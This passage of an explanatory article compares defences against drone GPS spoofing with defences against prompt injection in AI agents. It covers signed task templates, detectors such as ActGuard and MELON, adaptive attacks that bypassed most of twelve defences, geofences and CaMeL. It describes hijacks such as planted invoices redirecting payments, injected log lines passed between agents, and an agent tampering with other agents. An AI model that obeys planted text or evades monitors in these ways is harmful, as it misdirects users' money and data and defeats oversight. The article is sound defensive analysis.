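The remaining 8.3% for GPT-4o-mini came from a single task, in which the attacker only wanted the agent to mention a particular hotel in its answer. NCS checks tool calls, not wording, so it could not prevent this.

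The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 36, so the test was small. With no successful attacks in 36 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 8%. The tests mainly show that the software worked as intended. The design is a better reason to expect few failures, because a call that does not fit the template fails the comparison however the attacker worded his text.

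A second test used 85 cases in which the planted text asked for the right tool but the wrong details, such as a different bank account. Without NCS, the attacks succeeded every time on GPT-4o-mini and 51.8% of the time on DeepSeek-Chat. They succeeded only 9.4% of the time on GPT-5 Reasoning, but mostly because the model produced just 12 usable calls, eight of which the attacker had changed. With NCS, none of the attacks succeeded on any model. A simple list of permitted tools would have stopped none of them, because they all used permitted tools.

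On 30 simulated office tasks with no attack, the agent fully completed five without NCS and four with it. With NCS, it also passed fewer of the tasks' intermediate checkpoints, 26.9% on average instead of 32.8%. When Weng and colleagues planted hostile files among the documents, the agent without NCS followed them in six of the 30 tasks and fully completed only one task. With NCS, it followed none of them and still fully completed four tasks.

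### One payment under a signed order

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill, a case adapted from Weng and colleagues' tests. Her software turns the request into two steps. The first is to read the new messages in the company's invoice mailbox. The second is to pay the electricity company at a fixed account number, with the agent filling in an amount of up to $100. The clerk checks the steps and signs them.

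The controller verifies the clerk's signature and releases the first step. The agent opens the mailbox and finds an invoice for $85 and an email from a stranger telling it to pay $500 to a different account. Nobody with authority has signed this email, but the agent has to read it to find out whether it is an invoice. The model's context window now contains the clerk's order, the invoice and the stranger's command.

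The controller releases the second step. If the stranger's email has influenced the model, it may propose paying him $500. The controller compares the proposal with the template, finds the wrong account number and an amount over the limit, and blocks the payment. It can do this without identifying the email as an attack or the reason for the proposal. If the model instead proposes paying $85 to the electricity company, the call fits the template and the bank makes the payment.

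Suppose the stranger sends a fake electricity invoice for $99. The model treats it as genuine and proposes paying $99 to the real electricity company. The controller allows the payment, and the clerk's employer overpays by $14. The email contained a false observation rather than a forged command, and the signed order could only limit the damage. The clerk could have prevented the overpayment by fixing the amount at $85, but she would have had to read the real invoice herself, which is part of the work she wanted the agent to do.

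### What unsigned text can still change

An unsigned command has no further effect on the flight once the autopilot rejects it. But when a controller refuses an agent's tool call, the text that prompted the call stays in the context window and can affect what the model does next.

Weng and colleagues measured this with an adaptive attack on Llama3-8B, a small open model. Planted instructions hijacked the unprotected model in 3% of cases, and optimising their text against the model raised this to 84%. With NCS, no attacks succeeded, but the model still tried to call the attacker's tool in 76% of cases. NCS refused those calls but did little to stop the planted instructions from influencing the model.

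A signature check therefore protects only the actions it controls. The librarian in the earlier example could sign every step of her order for a newsletter and still receive it in rhyme, because every tool call would match a step she signed. Weng and colleagues suggest that a clinical assistant could draft recommendations freely but would need signed authority to change a patient's records. That would stop a planted instruction from changing a prescription directly, but the instruction could still corrupt a recommendation, and a doctor who believes it may sign the wrong prescription herself.

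A check that the model must help carry out is weaker still. FATH, a 2024 authentication scheme, depends on tags that the model writes in its output. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, attacks against FATH still succeeded in 2.8% of cases on DeepSeek-Chat and 13.9% on GPT-4o-mini.

### A genuine sender without the right to command

Even if every email an agent received had a valid signature, the signatures would only identify the senders. The agent would still have to determine which requests to carry out. If a salesman emails the recruiting assistant to cancel tomorrow's interviews, his signature proves that he sent the message but doesn't give him the authority to cancel interviews.

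Proving who sent an instruction (authentication) doesn't establish that the sender has permission for the particular action requested (authorization). The print shop producing the librarian's newsletter, for example, may set the length of its paragraphs but may not ask for the subscribers' addresses, and both requests could arrive in the same signed email. Somebody has to write down what the print shop may decide, or the model has to infer it from the librarian's order.

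Drone operators can mostly avoid having to tell senders apart, because a small drone usually has one operator and nobody else should be commanding it. MAVLink's shared key does not distinguish between senders. An agent that works for a whole office needs to make many such distinctions, and they may change with each task.

### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow what they called the instruction hierarchy. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes this as teaching models to give different priority to an application's own instructions and to outside input, and notes that it requires retraining the model on a lot of specially made data. OpenAI's current chain of command also ranks instructions by source, although its latest emphasis on the intention behind them requires more judgement than a fixed ranking does.

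Some models rank instructions by their source. The markers that show such a model where each piece of text came from are usually accurate, but it is uncertain how much weight the model will give them when the text contradicts them.

More persuasive wording doesn't help an attacker get past a key check, because forging one of NCS's signatures would take around 2^128 operations, far more than any computer could perform. Wording can, however, decide whether an attack succeeds against a trained ranking. Weng and colleagues class trained defences as "statistical", because text unlike anything in the training data may get past them, and checks on actions as "deterministic", because these hold whatever the model produces. If its rules are wrong, a deterministic check will repeat the same mistake, such as approving the fake $99 invoice every time.

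Training also covers cases that a key check cannot, including the wording of a summary and requests too loose to turn into templates. In the AgentDojo test, GPT-5 Reasoning resisted every attack without NCS, and the newest models resist injections better than earlier ones. For a research assistant that only reads and summarises, a well-trained ranking may be enough, and a signed list of steps would be impractical. An agent that can move money should have the key check as well, since even a rare failure could be expensive.

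### Signed tool descriptions and signed requests

An agent learns what a tool does from a written description in its context window, so whoever controls the description can plant an instruction there. Neelou and colleagues list this "tool poisoning" among the known risks of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. They also list servers that impersonate genuine ones.

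If a tool's publisher signed its description, a customer could verify where the description came from and whether it had changed since she approved it. This would expose impostors and later tampering by outsiders, but not an instruction the publisher had planted from the start, because the publisher's signature would be valid.

A2AS, the framework that Neelou and colleagues propose, uses "behaviour certificates" that list the tools, files and commands an agent may use. The agent's developer can issue the certificate, or the customer can inspect the agent and issue one. Software blocks anything not listed, even if the agent reads a poisoned description.

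A2AS also attaches a short hash to each prompt to reveal tampering. Neelou and colleagues compare this to signing with a secret key, but they don't mention a key when they describe the calculation. Without one, an attacker who changed the prompt could compute a new hash, as he could with MAVLink's checksum. Neelou and colleagues report no tests of the framework.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs the agent's requests to its tools instead of the tools' descriptions. Software records the request, the tool, the permitted scope and the time in a "manifest", and signs the manifest if it complies with a policy. A verifier checks the signature before the tool runs, and a tamper-evident log keeps a record.

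In tests with up to 50,000 manifests, the system rejected more than 98.7% of those that were expired, malformed, replayed or against policy. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds. Jamshidi and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on an attacker's chance of getting a bad manifest accepted:

P ≤ 2^−λ + ε/T + 2^−κ

The first and last terms, for forged signatures and undetected tampering, are negligible with modern cryptography. The middle term covers replay, where T is how long a manifest stays valid and ε is the timing uncertainty from clock drift and network delays. If a manifest is valid for one minute and the timing is uncertain by half a second, this term is about 0.8%, so the time check is weaker than the signature, as it is in MAVLink.

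Signing protects the request on its way from the model to the tool. If a planted instruction leads the model to make a request that the policy allows, the software will sign it too.

### Signed reasoning at Anthropic and Google

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. In a multi-step task, the customer's software may have to send this reasoning back to the provider along with each tool's result. An intruder in that software could alter the reasoning on the way.

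Anthropic and Google both attach signatures to model output to prevent or detect forgery. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* shows a signature field on each block of Claude's reasoning. The field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form and lets the service verify that Claude generated the block, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar field for Gemini that can also accompany tool calls. Gemini 3 returns an error if the customer's software does not send back the signature that came with a tool call.

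These fields have purposes besides security, and security may not be the main one at Google. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says the strict checking is meant to improve the model's tool calling, because the signature preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four large providers and found no equivalent to Anthropic's and Google's signatures at OpenAI or AWS. OpenAI checks that tool calls have the right structure and AWS logs activity, but neither signs individual calls. Ansari also points out that the existing signatures prove integrity only to the provider. A bank that received a payment request from an agent could not use them to check which model had made the request, let alone which person had ordered it.

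These signatures also do not reveal prompt injections. If a planted instruction influences Claude's reasoning, Claude still generates that reasoning, so the signature on it is valid.

Signature checks can also reject legitimate work. On 23 January 2026, some Claude customers began receiving invalid-signature errors. Anthropic's incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), advised customers not to mix traffic between Anthropic's own platform and the versions of Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic fixed the problem for new requests within hours, but conversations started on one platform during the incident could still fail on another. Drone owners face a similar risk, since losing a key can lock them out of their own aircraft.

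### When a genuine agent is hijacked

Agents increasingly take instructions from other agents and may need to identify the person behind a request. *HDP* (2026) proposes a signed record of human delegation that uses short-lived tokens, each tied to one session. The Intent Provenance Protocol, a rival design that is incompatible with HDP, requires agents to consult a central registry before every action. A registry can withdraw an agent's authority immediately, but the agent cannot work when the registry is unreachable. A short-lived token avoids this dependence, although a thief may be able to use a stolen one until it expires.

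Tokens and keys don't show whether an agent is still doing what its user wanted. A hijacked agent keeps its credentials, just as a hacked ground station keeps the drone's signing key, so other agents will correctly conclude that its messages came from it. Neelou and colleagues describe a company where one agent reads system logs and another repairs faults. An attacker plants an instruction in a log file, and the first agent passes it to the second, which can change the company's systems. Authenticating the first agent would not stop this, because it did send the message.

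A record of how an instruction was passed down helps more, because it includes limits on permissions as well as identity. Under Rajagopalan and Rao's design, a hijacked agent can sign new instructions but cannot give them more permissions than it received. They acknowledge that it can still misuse the permissions it has. Under NCS, a hijacked agent cannot sign anything, so it can only propose calls that fit the step the controller has released.

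The AgentCore hijack described earlier shows why limits on an agent's permissions matter more than proof of its identity. A perfect identity check would have confirmed that the hijacked agent belonged to the account, and Amazon's default permissions would still have let it tamper with the account's other agents. Permissions based on the agent's job would have blocked the tampering.

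## Detecting a hijack in progress

A drone can detect false satellite positions by comparing them with estimates from its other sensors. Recent detectors have caught more than 90% of simulated attacks, but few researchers have tested one in flight. Developers of AI agents look for prompt injections by screening incoming text, checking proposed actions and monitoring whole runs. These methods stop many known attacks, but attackers who adapt to them often get through. A 2025 study bypassed twelve defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. False alarms are a problem for both drones and AI agents because real attacks are rare in most settings.

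### Comparing a reading with a prediction

An autopilot can test each satellite position before using it. It predicts from its motion sensors where the drone should be and subtracts that prediction from the position the receiver reports. ArduPilot calls the difference an "innovation". A difference of 12 metres would be suspicious from a good receiver in an open field but ordinary from a poor one between tall buildings, so the autopilot divides it by the error it expects:

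score = |measured position − predicted position| / expected error

The expected error combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the receiver:

expected error = √(prediction error² + receiver error²)

Suppose the prediction is typically wrong by 1.8 metres and the receiver by 2.4 metres. The combined expected error is then 3 metres. If the reported position jumps 12 metres away from the prediction, the jump scores 12 / 3 = 4. With a limit of 3, the autopilot rejects the position and continues with its prediction. A jump of 6 metres would score 2 and pass.

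ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes test results on a scale where the limit is always 1. The autopilot rejects data that score higher, and good sensors typically stay below 0.3 in flight.

A lower limit catches smaller jumps but rejects more genuine readings. If the errors follow a bell curve, a genuine reading will exceed a limit of 3 about once in 370 times. A receiver that reports ten positions a second would therefore produce a false rejection every 37 seconds on average, so a single rejection is not a sign of an attack. Raising the limit to 4 would reduce false rejections to about one every 26 minutes, but the 12-metre jump would then only just reach the limit.

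A high score shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* includes the log of a real flight in which outside interference, probably from a powerful nearby radio tower, corrupted the drone's GPS positions and speeds. The drone switched to landing soon after both scores passed its failsafe threshold. It would have done the same if a crude spoofing attack had caused the mismatch.

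A bad motion sensor or compass can also cause a mismatch. PX4 can guard against this by running several estimates at once, each from a different combination of sensors, and using the most consistent one. But if every combination includes the same satellite receiver, a false position can shift all the estimates together.

### Adding up small differences

Errors that grow gradually are harder to notice, because each new position can be close enough to the prediction to pass. One remedy is to add up the small differences instead of judging each reading separately. The usual method is a cumulative sum test, or CUSUM:

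new total = max(0, old total + score − allowance)

The allowance is slightly more than a normal score, so the total keeps falling back to zero in ordinary flight. Suppose the allowance is 1 and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. If a false signal makes every reading score 2, no reading exceeds the single-reading limit of 3. But each one adds 1 to the total (2 minus the allowance), so the fifth sets off the alarm.

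This works only if the prediction stays accurate while the evidence builds up. Motion sensors alone drift too quickly on a small drone, so researchers add a camera. *Detecting and Mitigating Attacks on GPS Devices*, a 2024 review, describes a system on a DJI Phantom 4 that calculated the drone's velocity twice, once from the camera and motion sensors and once from GPS. It reported spoofing if the two differed enough, and the review gives an average detection time of five seconds. *Exploring Multi-Channel GPS Receivers for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on UAVs* describes a similar method that compares the whole path seen by the camera with the GPS path.

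Like the motion sensors, a camera is not fully independent of GPS, because the drone normally uses satellite positions to correct drift in the camera's estimate. If those positions are false, the correction pulls the estimate towards the false track, and the difference between the estimate and GPS that should have raised the alarm disappears.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Detection-Aware Delayed Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV GNSS Spoofing Mitigation*, tested a way to prevent this. Their software quarantines each satellite position for several seconds while a cumulative test compares new positions with the camera's estimate. Only positions that clear the quarantine can correct the camera's estimate. If the test raises an alarm, the software works backwards through the quarantined positions and discards the suspicious ones.

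In 100 simulated flights with the slowest drift tested, the detector caught the attack in 96% of flights with a 10-second quarantine, after about nine seconds on average. With a 15-second quarantine, it caught the attack in every flight. Without a quarantine, it did not work against gradual drift. With the chosen parameters, it raised a false alarm in about 3% of simulated flights without an attack.

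The quarantine makes normal navigation less accurate. With no attack, typical position error rose from 0.47 metres without a quarantine to 1.40 metres with a 10-second quarantine and 1.85 metres with a 15-second one. Quarantines of 20 seconds or more raised the false-alarm rate to between 10% and 20%, because the camera's drift began to look like spoofing.

A 3% false-alarm rate per flight also depends on flight length. The simulated attack flights lasted about two minutes. If the flights without attacks were equally long and false alarms came at a steady rate, a half-hour flight would have about a 37% chance of at least one false alarm.

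### Learned detectors and swarms

A neural network can learn patterns in the differences that a simple sum misses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors*, compared their own network, QUADFormer, with older methods on modelled sensor noise. They measured precision, the share of alarms that were real, and recall, the share of attacks that the detector caught:

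| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum test | 69–75% | 58–76% |
| QUADFormer | 89–92% | 93–97% |

The cumulative test did worse here than in the quarantine study, but the results are not comparable because the attacks, noise and sensors differed. Wang and colleagues designed the best-performing method themselves, although they gave the competing neural networks the same processed input as their own method.

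Drones flying in a group can compare positions, which exposes a false position on one drone but not an error that all of them share. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) proves that any test that uses only the drones' relative positions gives the same result when every reported position shifts equally. In the paper's simulations, one such test flagged a shared shift only 1.7% of the time, less often than the 5% false-alarm rate it was set for. The receiver in the White Sands demonstration had a similar weakness, because it checked satellite signals only against each other and the counterfeit signals all agreed.

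The remedy is a reference from outside the group, such as a fixed radio beacon or a camera that recognises landmarks. With such references on some of the drones, Park and Yoo could recover the true positions of the others with a median error of 0.39 metres, although the false signals had shifted them by about 10 metres. A separate monitor of each drone's own sensors detected all 20 simulated attacks at each main setting they tested, but it raised a false alarm in one of ten flights without an attack. Ten flights are too few to estimate that rate well, and the true figure could be below 1% or above 40%.

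### How much of this evidence comes from flight

Nearly all of these figures come from simulations. Zhang and colleagues also tested their detector on a real drone, but it sat still on an indoor bench and received the false signals through a cable. In the two cases they describe in detail, a 10-second quarantine caught the attack and a 5-second one missed it, as their simulations had predicted. Because the drone did not move in response to the false position, this test left out the feedback between navigation and steering that their simulator was built to include.

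*QUADFormer* (2024), an earlier paper on the same detector, describes outdoor flights with a real quadrotor and calls such tests rare in existing research. The network took about a second to run on the drone, which would keep using the false position during that time. The Phantom 4 system also ran on a real aircraft. Both are evidence that the equipment can work, but a detection time doesn't show how often a system catches attacks, and neither result shows how many false alarms an operator should expect over a season of ordinary flying.

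Flight tests are hard to arrange because false satellite signals can escape and affect other aircraft. Sharifi and colleagues add that learned detectors lack training data covering the variety of real spoofing. Field tests are often missing from published work. *SoK* (Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh, 2026), a review of 1,899 studies on attacks against uncrewed vehicles, records whether each study used simulation, a laboratory or the field, and treats missing error rates and field tests as research gaps.

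A large antenna array can help a receiver distinguish real signals from false ones by their direction, but Zeng and colleagues point out that many such methods need more payload capacity and computing power than drones have. A camera is attractive partly because many drones already carry one.

### Screening text before an agent reads it

The most direct way to detect a prompt injection is to look for it in the incoming text. Developers train a classifier, a small model separate from the agent, on examples of harmless text and known attacks. The classifier scores each document by how closely it resembles an attack. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software removes the suspicious passage or withholds the whole document from the agent.

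Setting the limit involves the same tradeoff as on a drone. If it is too low, the classifier removes legitimate text, and if it is too high, attacks get through. But a drone's score measures a physical quantity, the distance from a predicted position, whereas a classifier's score measures only resemblance to its training examples, which an attacker can influence by choosing his words.

Legitimate documents also contain instructions, such as the printer's guidelines for the librarian's newsletter. A classifier that removes these instructions makes the agent safer but prevents it from doing its job.

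### Checking whether an action serves the task

Software can check what the agent is about to do instead of judging the text it reads. Task Shield, a 2025 design, checks every tool call against the user's stated goal. If a recruiter asks an agent to score job applications, opening a CV serves that goal, but forwarding applicants' details to a stranger does not. This check can flag the forwarding call even if the text that prompted it doesn't look suspicious.

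*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that closely resembles the drone's consistency test. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it is likely to need next. Before the next tool call runs, software compares it with that prediction. An unexpected tool triggers an investigation rather than an automatic ban, because the agent may have learned something that justifies a change of plan.

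The software hides passages from the agent's reading one at a time and calculates how much each one had favoured the unexpected tool over the expected one:

influence of a passage = advantage of the unexpected tool with the passage − its advantage without the passage

Suppose the recruiting assistant was expected to open the next CV but proposes to forward a file. If hiding one line of a CV makes forwarding much less likely, that line is probably the cause. A second model, the verifier, then judges whether the line is a planted instruction. If so, the software masks only that line, and the agent chooses its next step again.

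An attacker might change only the details of a tool call, such as the address on an interview invitation, without changing which tool the agent calls. ActGuard therefore also traces the details of each call back to the passages they came from and sends those passages to the verifier.

Wang and colleagues report that ActGuard reduced successful attacks to about the level of the best existing defences, while the agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did without an attack. They also tested how far ahead an agent can usefully predict. On GPT-4o-mini, predicting one step at a time scored 65.89% for planning effectiveness, and planning the whole task at the start scored 10.17%. An agent often can't know what it will need until it has read the next document, whereas a drone's position a second from now can be predicted closely from its current position and speed.

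An attacker could also influence the prediction, because the agent makes it after reading everything so far. Text planted early in a task could affect both the expected tool and the proposed one. The influence calculation uses a small open model in place of the agent by default, and the passage that most influenced the small model may not be the one that influenced the agent.

### Monitoring the whole run

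Other methods compare two complete runs. MELON, a defence from 2025, runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request probably did not cause it, so MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. For example, if an assistant tries to forward applicants' details even when asked only for a summary, the instruction to forward them probably came from the tool output.

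Data Sentinel, also from 2025, uses a test with a known answer. It asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the document that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed an instruction in the document instead.

A monitor that checks only whether the agent completed the user's task can miss a hijack. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested an unprotected open model, Qwen3.5-9B, against an attacker that adapted to the agent during each run. Attacks succeeded in 41.3% of runs. The agent completed the user's task in 61.1% of runs, and in 39.6% it did so without also carrying out the attack. In about 21% of runs it completed the task and carried out the attack, so more than half of the successful attacks left the user with a finished task and no obvious reason to look further.

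The software that scored those runs checked the tool-call log or the final state of the simulated accounts. It could recognise a successful attack because the researchers had specified the attacker's goal. An office using a real agent has the same records but doesn't know what an attacker might want, so its monitor has to recognise harm without knowing what form it will take.

*CoER* mainly covers training the agent to resist attacks, an alternative to detecting them. After the same model practised against evolving attackers and then learned from verified examples of safe work, adaptive attacks succeeded in only 0.2% of runs, and the model completed 76.2% of tasks safely. The attacker in the final test could revise its text during a run, but the researchers did not retrain it against the finished agent, so a new attacker might do better. Even so, training this effective would leave far fewer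 hijacks for a detector to catch.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Defences that perform well against a fixed list of attacks can fail against attacks adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested twelve defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but in the new tests most failed more than 90% of the time.

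The twelve defenses were not all detectors. Three relied on extra wording in the prompt, three on training the model, four on classifiers and two on secret tests. Two of the twelve were mainly meant to stop users from obtaining harmful material, which is a different problem from prompt injection.

Among the classifiers, adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who did not know how it worked and 95% of the time against one who did. Data Sentinel failed in every case tested. Among the other approaches, two methods that relied on wording allowed as few as 1% of fixed attacks to succeed but more than 95% of adapted ones. A trained model allowed 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adapted ones.

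More than 500 people competed as attackers in an online contest, and together they succeeded in every scenario. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of the scenarios.

These are worst-case rates, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and let the automated attacks on classifiers see the classifier's score after each attempt. A stranger who plants a web page usually has neither advantage. The researchers tested each defence under conditions close to those in its original paper, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. They still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, but found that adding more classifiers did not solve the problem.

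### What happened with a weaker attacker

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave the attacker much less help. He could see only whether an attempt had succeeded, did not know which defence he faced, and had few attempts. They tested ten defences with five models. On GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the results for four of the defences were:

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
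|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (removes planted text) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (plans and checks actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, so a buyer who saw only those results would have thought it the best of the four. Adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and less often against PIGuard, so it still provided some protection.

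The result depends heavily on the model the classifier protects. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted attacks got past PIGuard and hijacked the agent only 4.6% of the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time even without a defence, so a low rate on that model is weak evidence that an added defence works. The models discussed earlier, such as GPT-6 Astra, are newer than any of these.

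The attacks' success also depended on the user's request. Ma and colleagues distinguished tasks that fully specify an action, such as changing an address to one the user supplies, from tasks that leave the action to outside content, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. When a user has asked an agent to follow whatever a page says, a classifier or a check against the user's goal has little basis for flagging an extra item as suspicious.

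PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier removed so much legitimate content that agents completed a quarter to a half fewer tasks when nobody was attacking them. DRIFT reduced the completion rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%. Some defences that enforce rules outside the model resisted adapted attacks better.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a company's agents read a million documents, and one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. A classifier misses 1% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones:

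| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

The classifier caught 99 of the 100 attacks, but only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about one in 102, were real. An employee who spent a minute on each alarm would need about 168 hours to review them all, more than four working weeks. She would probably start dismissing them without reading them carefully.

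In general, if p is the share of documents that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Catching the last poisoned document would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, while reducing false alarms would raise it much more. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier would have to flag only about one clean document in 10,000, down from one in 100.

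A second check can achieve this if its mistakes are independent of the first. If the company sent every flagged document to another detector with the same error rates, that detector would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks and only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. But two classifiers trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so both may flag the same clean documents and miss the same attacks.

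An adaptive attacker makes the figures worse, because the detector misses more attacks while raising just as many false alarms on clean documents.

The same arithmetic applies to drones. Suppose a detector catches 96% of spoofed flights and raises a false alarm on 3% of the others, roughly the rates in the simulations by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. If one flight in 10,000 is spoofed, the detector will raise about 300 false alarms for each attack it catches. If half of all flights are spoofed, as might happen near a war, about 97% of the alarms will be real. For the same reason, QUADFormer's precision of around 90% would not carry over to ordinary flying, where attacks are much rarer than in a test set.

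An operator can tolerate more false alarms when the machine's response to them is less disruptive. A drone that ignores GPS for ten seconds loses some accuracy, while an unnecessary landing could end its mission. Similarly, an agent that rereads a document more carefully wastes less of its user's time than one that stops work.

### What could act as an independent check for an agent

A drone can detect a spoofed satellite signal because the attacker does not control its motion sensors or camera, and physics ties their readings to the drone's real movement. No comparable law connects an agent's last action to its next one, but three other sources of evidence could provide a similar check.

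The first is the user's original request. It is the most independent of the three because an attacker who can only plant documents cannot change it. However, it often lacks detail. "Pay this month's electricity bill" rules out a payment to a stranger but does not give the amount. The model that compares the request with the proposed action can also be a weak point. If it reads the planted document too, the attacker can use that text to try to get the action approved. If it reads only the request and the proposed tool call, the attacker has much less opportunity to influence it, but it cannot check whether the amount matches the bill.

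A second source that the attacker cannot edit, such as the official register of nursing licences, can help with facts the request leaves out. Two websites are weaker evidence, because the same person may have written both or one may have copied the other. Park and Yoo found this problem in drone swarms, where agreement between drones does not reveal an error they all share. Several agents that have read the same poisoned page may likewise agree and all be wrong.

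The third source is a record of what the agent did, such as a mail server's log of sent messages or a bank's list of payments. Other software keeps these records, so planted text cannot alter them unless the agent has permission to edit them. They can show when an agent's report to its user differs from what it did. But a payment record shows only that money went to a certain account, and someone must still compare it with the request or the bill to decide whether the payment was correct. These records also appear only after the agent has acted, so they help most with actions that the user can reverse.

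The drone's advantage is smaller than its published detection rates suggest. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested only false positions that drifted at a constant rate, and they leave attackers who adapt to the detector to future work. Their 96% is therefore more comparable to PIGuard's perfect score on fixed attacks than to its score on adapted ones. A camera still limits the attacker, who has to keep the false track consistent with the ground below, but nobody has measured the detection rate against an attacker who adapts.

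## Limiting what a hijacked machine can do

Detectors miss some attacks, so designers also restrict what a drone or an AI agent can do after a hijack. A geofence stops a drone at a boundary no matter who is commanding it, but it relies on the drone's estimate of its own position. For an agent, software outside the model can check every tool call against rules. Two such systems, CaMeL and Progent, stopped most planted instructions in tests, including one test where the attacker adapted to Progent. False details in a permitted action are harder to stop without also blocking legitimate work, and agents under strict limits complete fewer tasks.

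### Geofences and flight limits

PX4's *Geofence* describes two kinds of boundary. The simpler one is a cylinder centred on the drone's home position, with a maximum radius and height. The other combines circles and polygons that the drone must stay inside or outside. Fences apply in every flight mode, including stored missions and manual control. The owner chooses what happens at the boundary, and the options in PX4's *geofence_result (UORB message)* include issuing a warning, holding position, returning, landing and ending the flight. Flight software can also cap a drone's speed.

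These checks work the same way regardless of who sent a command. Suppose a drone's fence has a radius of 300 metres, and an attacker forges an order to fly to a field five kilometres away. The drone flies about 300 metres and turns back, though the attacker may still be able to crash it inside the fence. The fence would also stop the drone if its operator had clicked the wrong spot on her map.

According to ArduPilot's *GeoFencing*, a plane that has crossed its geofence ignores the pilot's stick corrections until it is back inside, so those inputs cannot keep it outside. But the ground station or a switch on the pilot's controller can turn the fence off. The fence therefore restrains an attacker only if they cannot forge the command that disables it, so message signing protects the fence as well as the flight commands.

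### What a false position does to a fence

As noted earlier, spoofing can take a drone past its geofence, because the flight software checks the boundary against the computed position. The error in that position determines how far out the drone can go:

greatest true distance from home = fence radius + error in the computed position

With a 300-metre fence and the 200-metre error from the earlier example, the drone could be 500 metres from home before the software reacted. An owner can set the fence closer to home to allow for ordinary GPS errors, but an attacker may be able to create a larger error than she allowed for.

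In a simulation by Park and Yoo, gradual spoofing moved an ArduPilot drone by up to 5.6 metres while its reported position did not change and its built-in checks raised no alarm. A fence that used the reported position would not have detected the movement. Consistency tests like those described earlier can also protect a fence. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), a paper on monitoring autonomous aircraft, suggests one that compares GPS speed with accelerometer readings.

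An attacker can also trigger a fence on purpose, so a fence that works as designed can still serve the attacker. C4ISRNET (2019) reported on a study by the research group C4ADS of nearly 10,000 suspected cases of satellite spoofing, most of them discovered through ships. The false positions were all at airports. Many commercial drones have built-in fences that keep them away from airports, and Inside GNSS's *New Report Details GNSS Spoofing Including Denial-of-Service Attacks* says it has been widely suggested that the spoofers were using these fences to drive drones away.

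### A reference monitor for tool calls

An agent's equivalent of a geofence is a reference monitor between the model and its tools. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force, which said the monitor must check every action, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify that it works.

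A geofence easily meets the size requirement, since it mostly compares a position with a boundary, but it fails the tampering requirement if an unauthenticated command can switch it off. An agent's monitor can meet the requirement to check everything because the agent affects the outside world only through tool calls. The controller described earlier, which compared each call with a signed template, was such a monitor.

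An agent's rules are harder to write than a drone's. The owner of a survey drone can draw one fence around a field and use it all season. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent's rules have to change with its task. Sending an email is necessary if the user has asked the agent to update a colleague, but it may be a leak if she only asked for a summary of her unread messages. Rules loose enough for every task would stop few attacks, so a person or program has to write rules for each task without letting the attacker's text influence them.

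### How CaMeL works

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, builds on this idea. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed the design after what he considered two and a half years of alarmingly little progress.

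Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and TechSpot describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails, documents or web pages. It writes a short program that sets out the tool calls the task needs.
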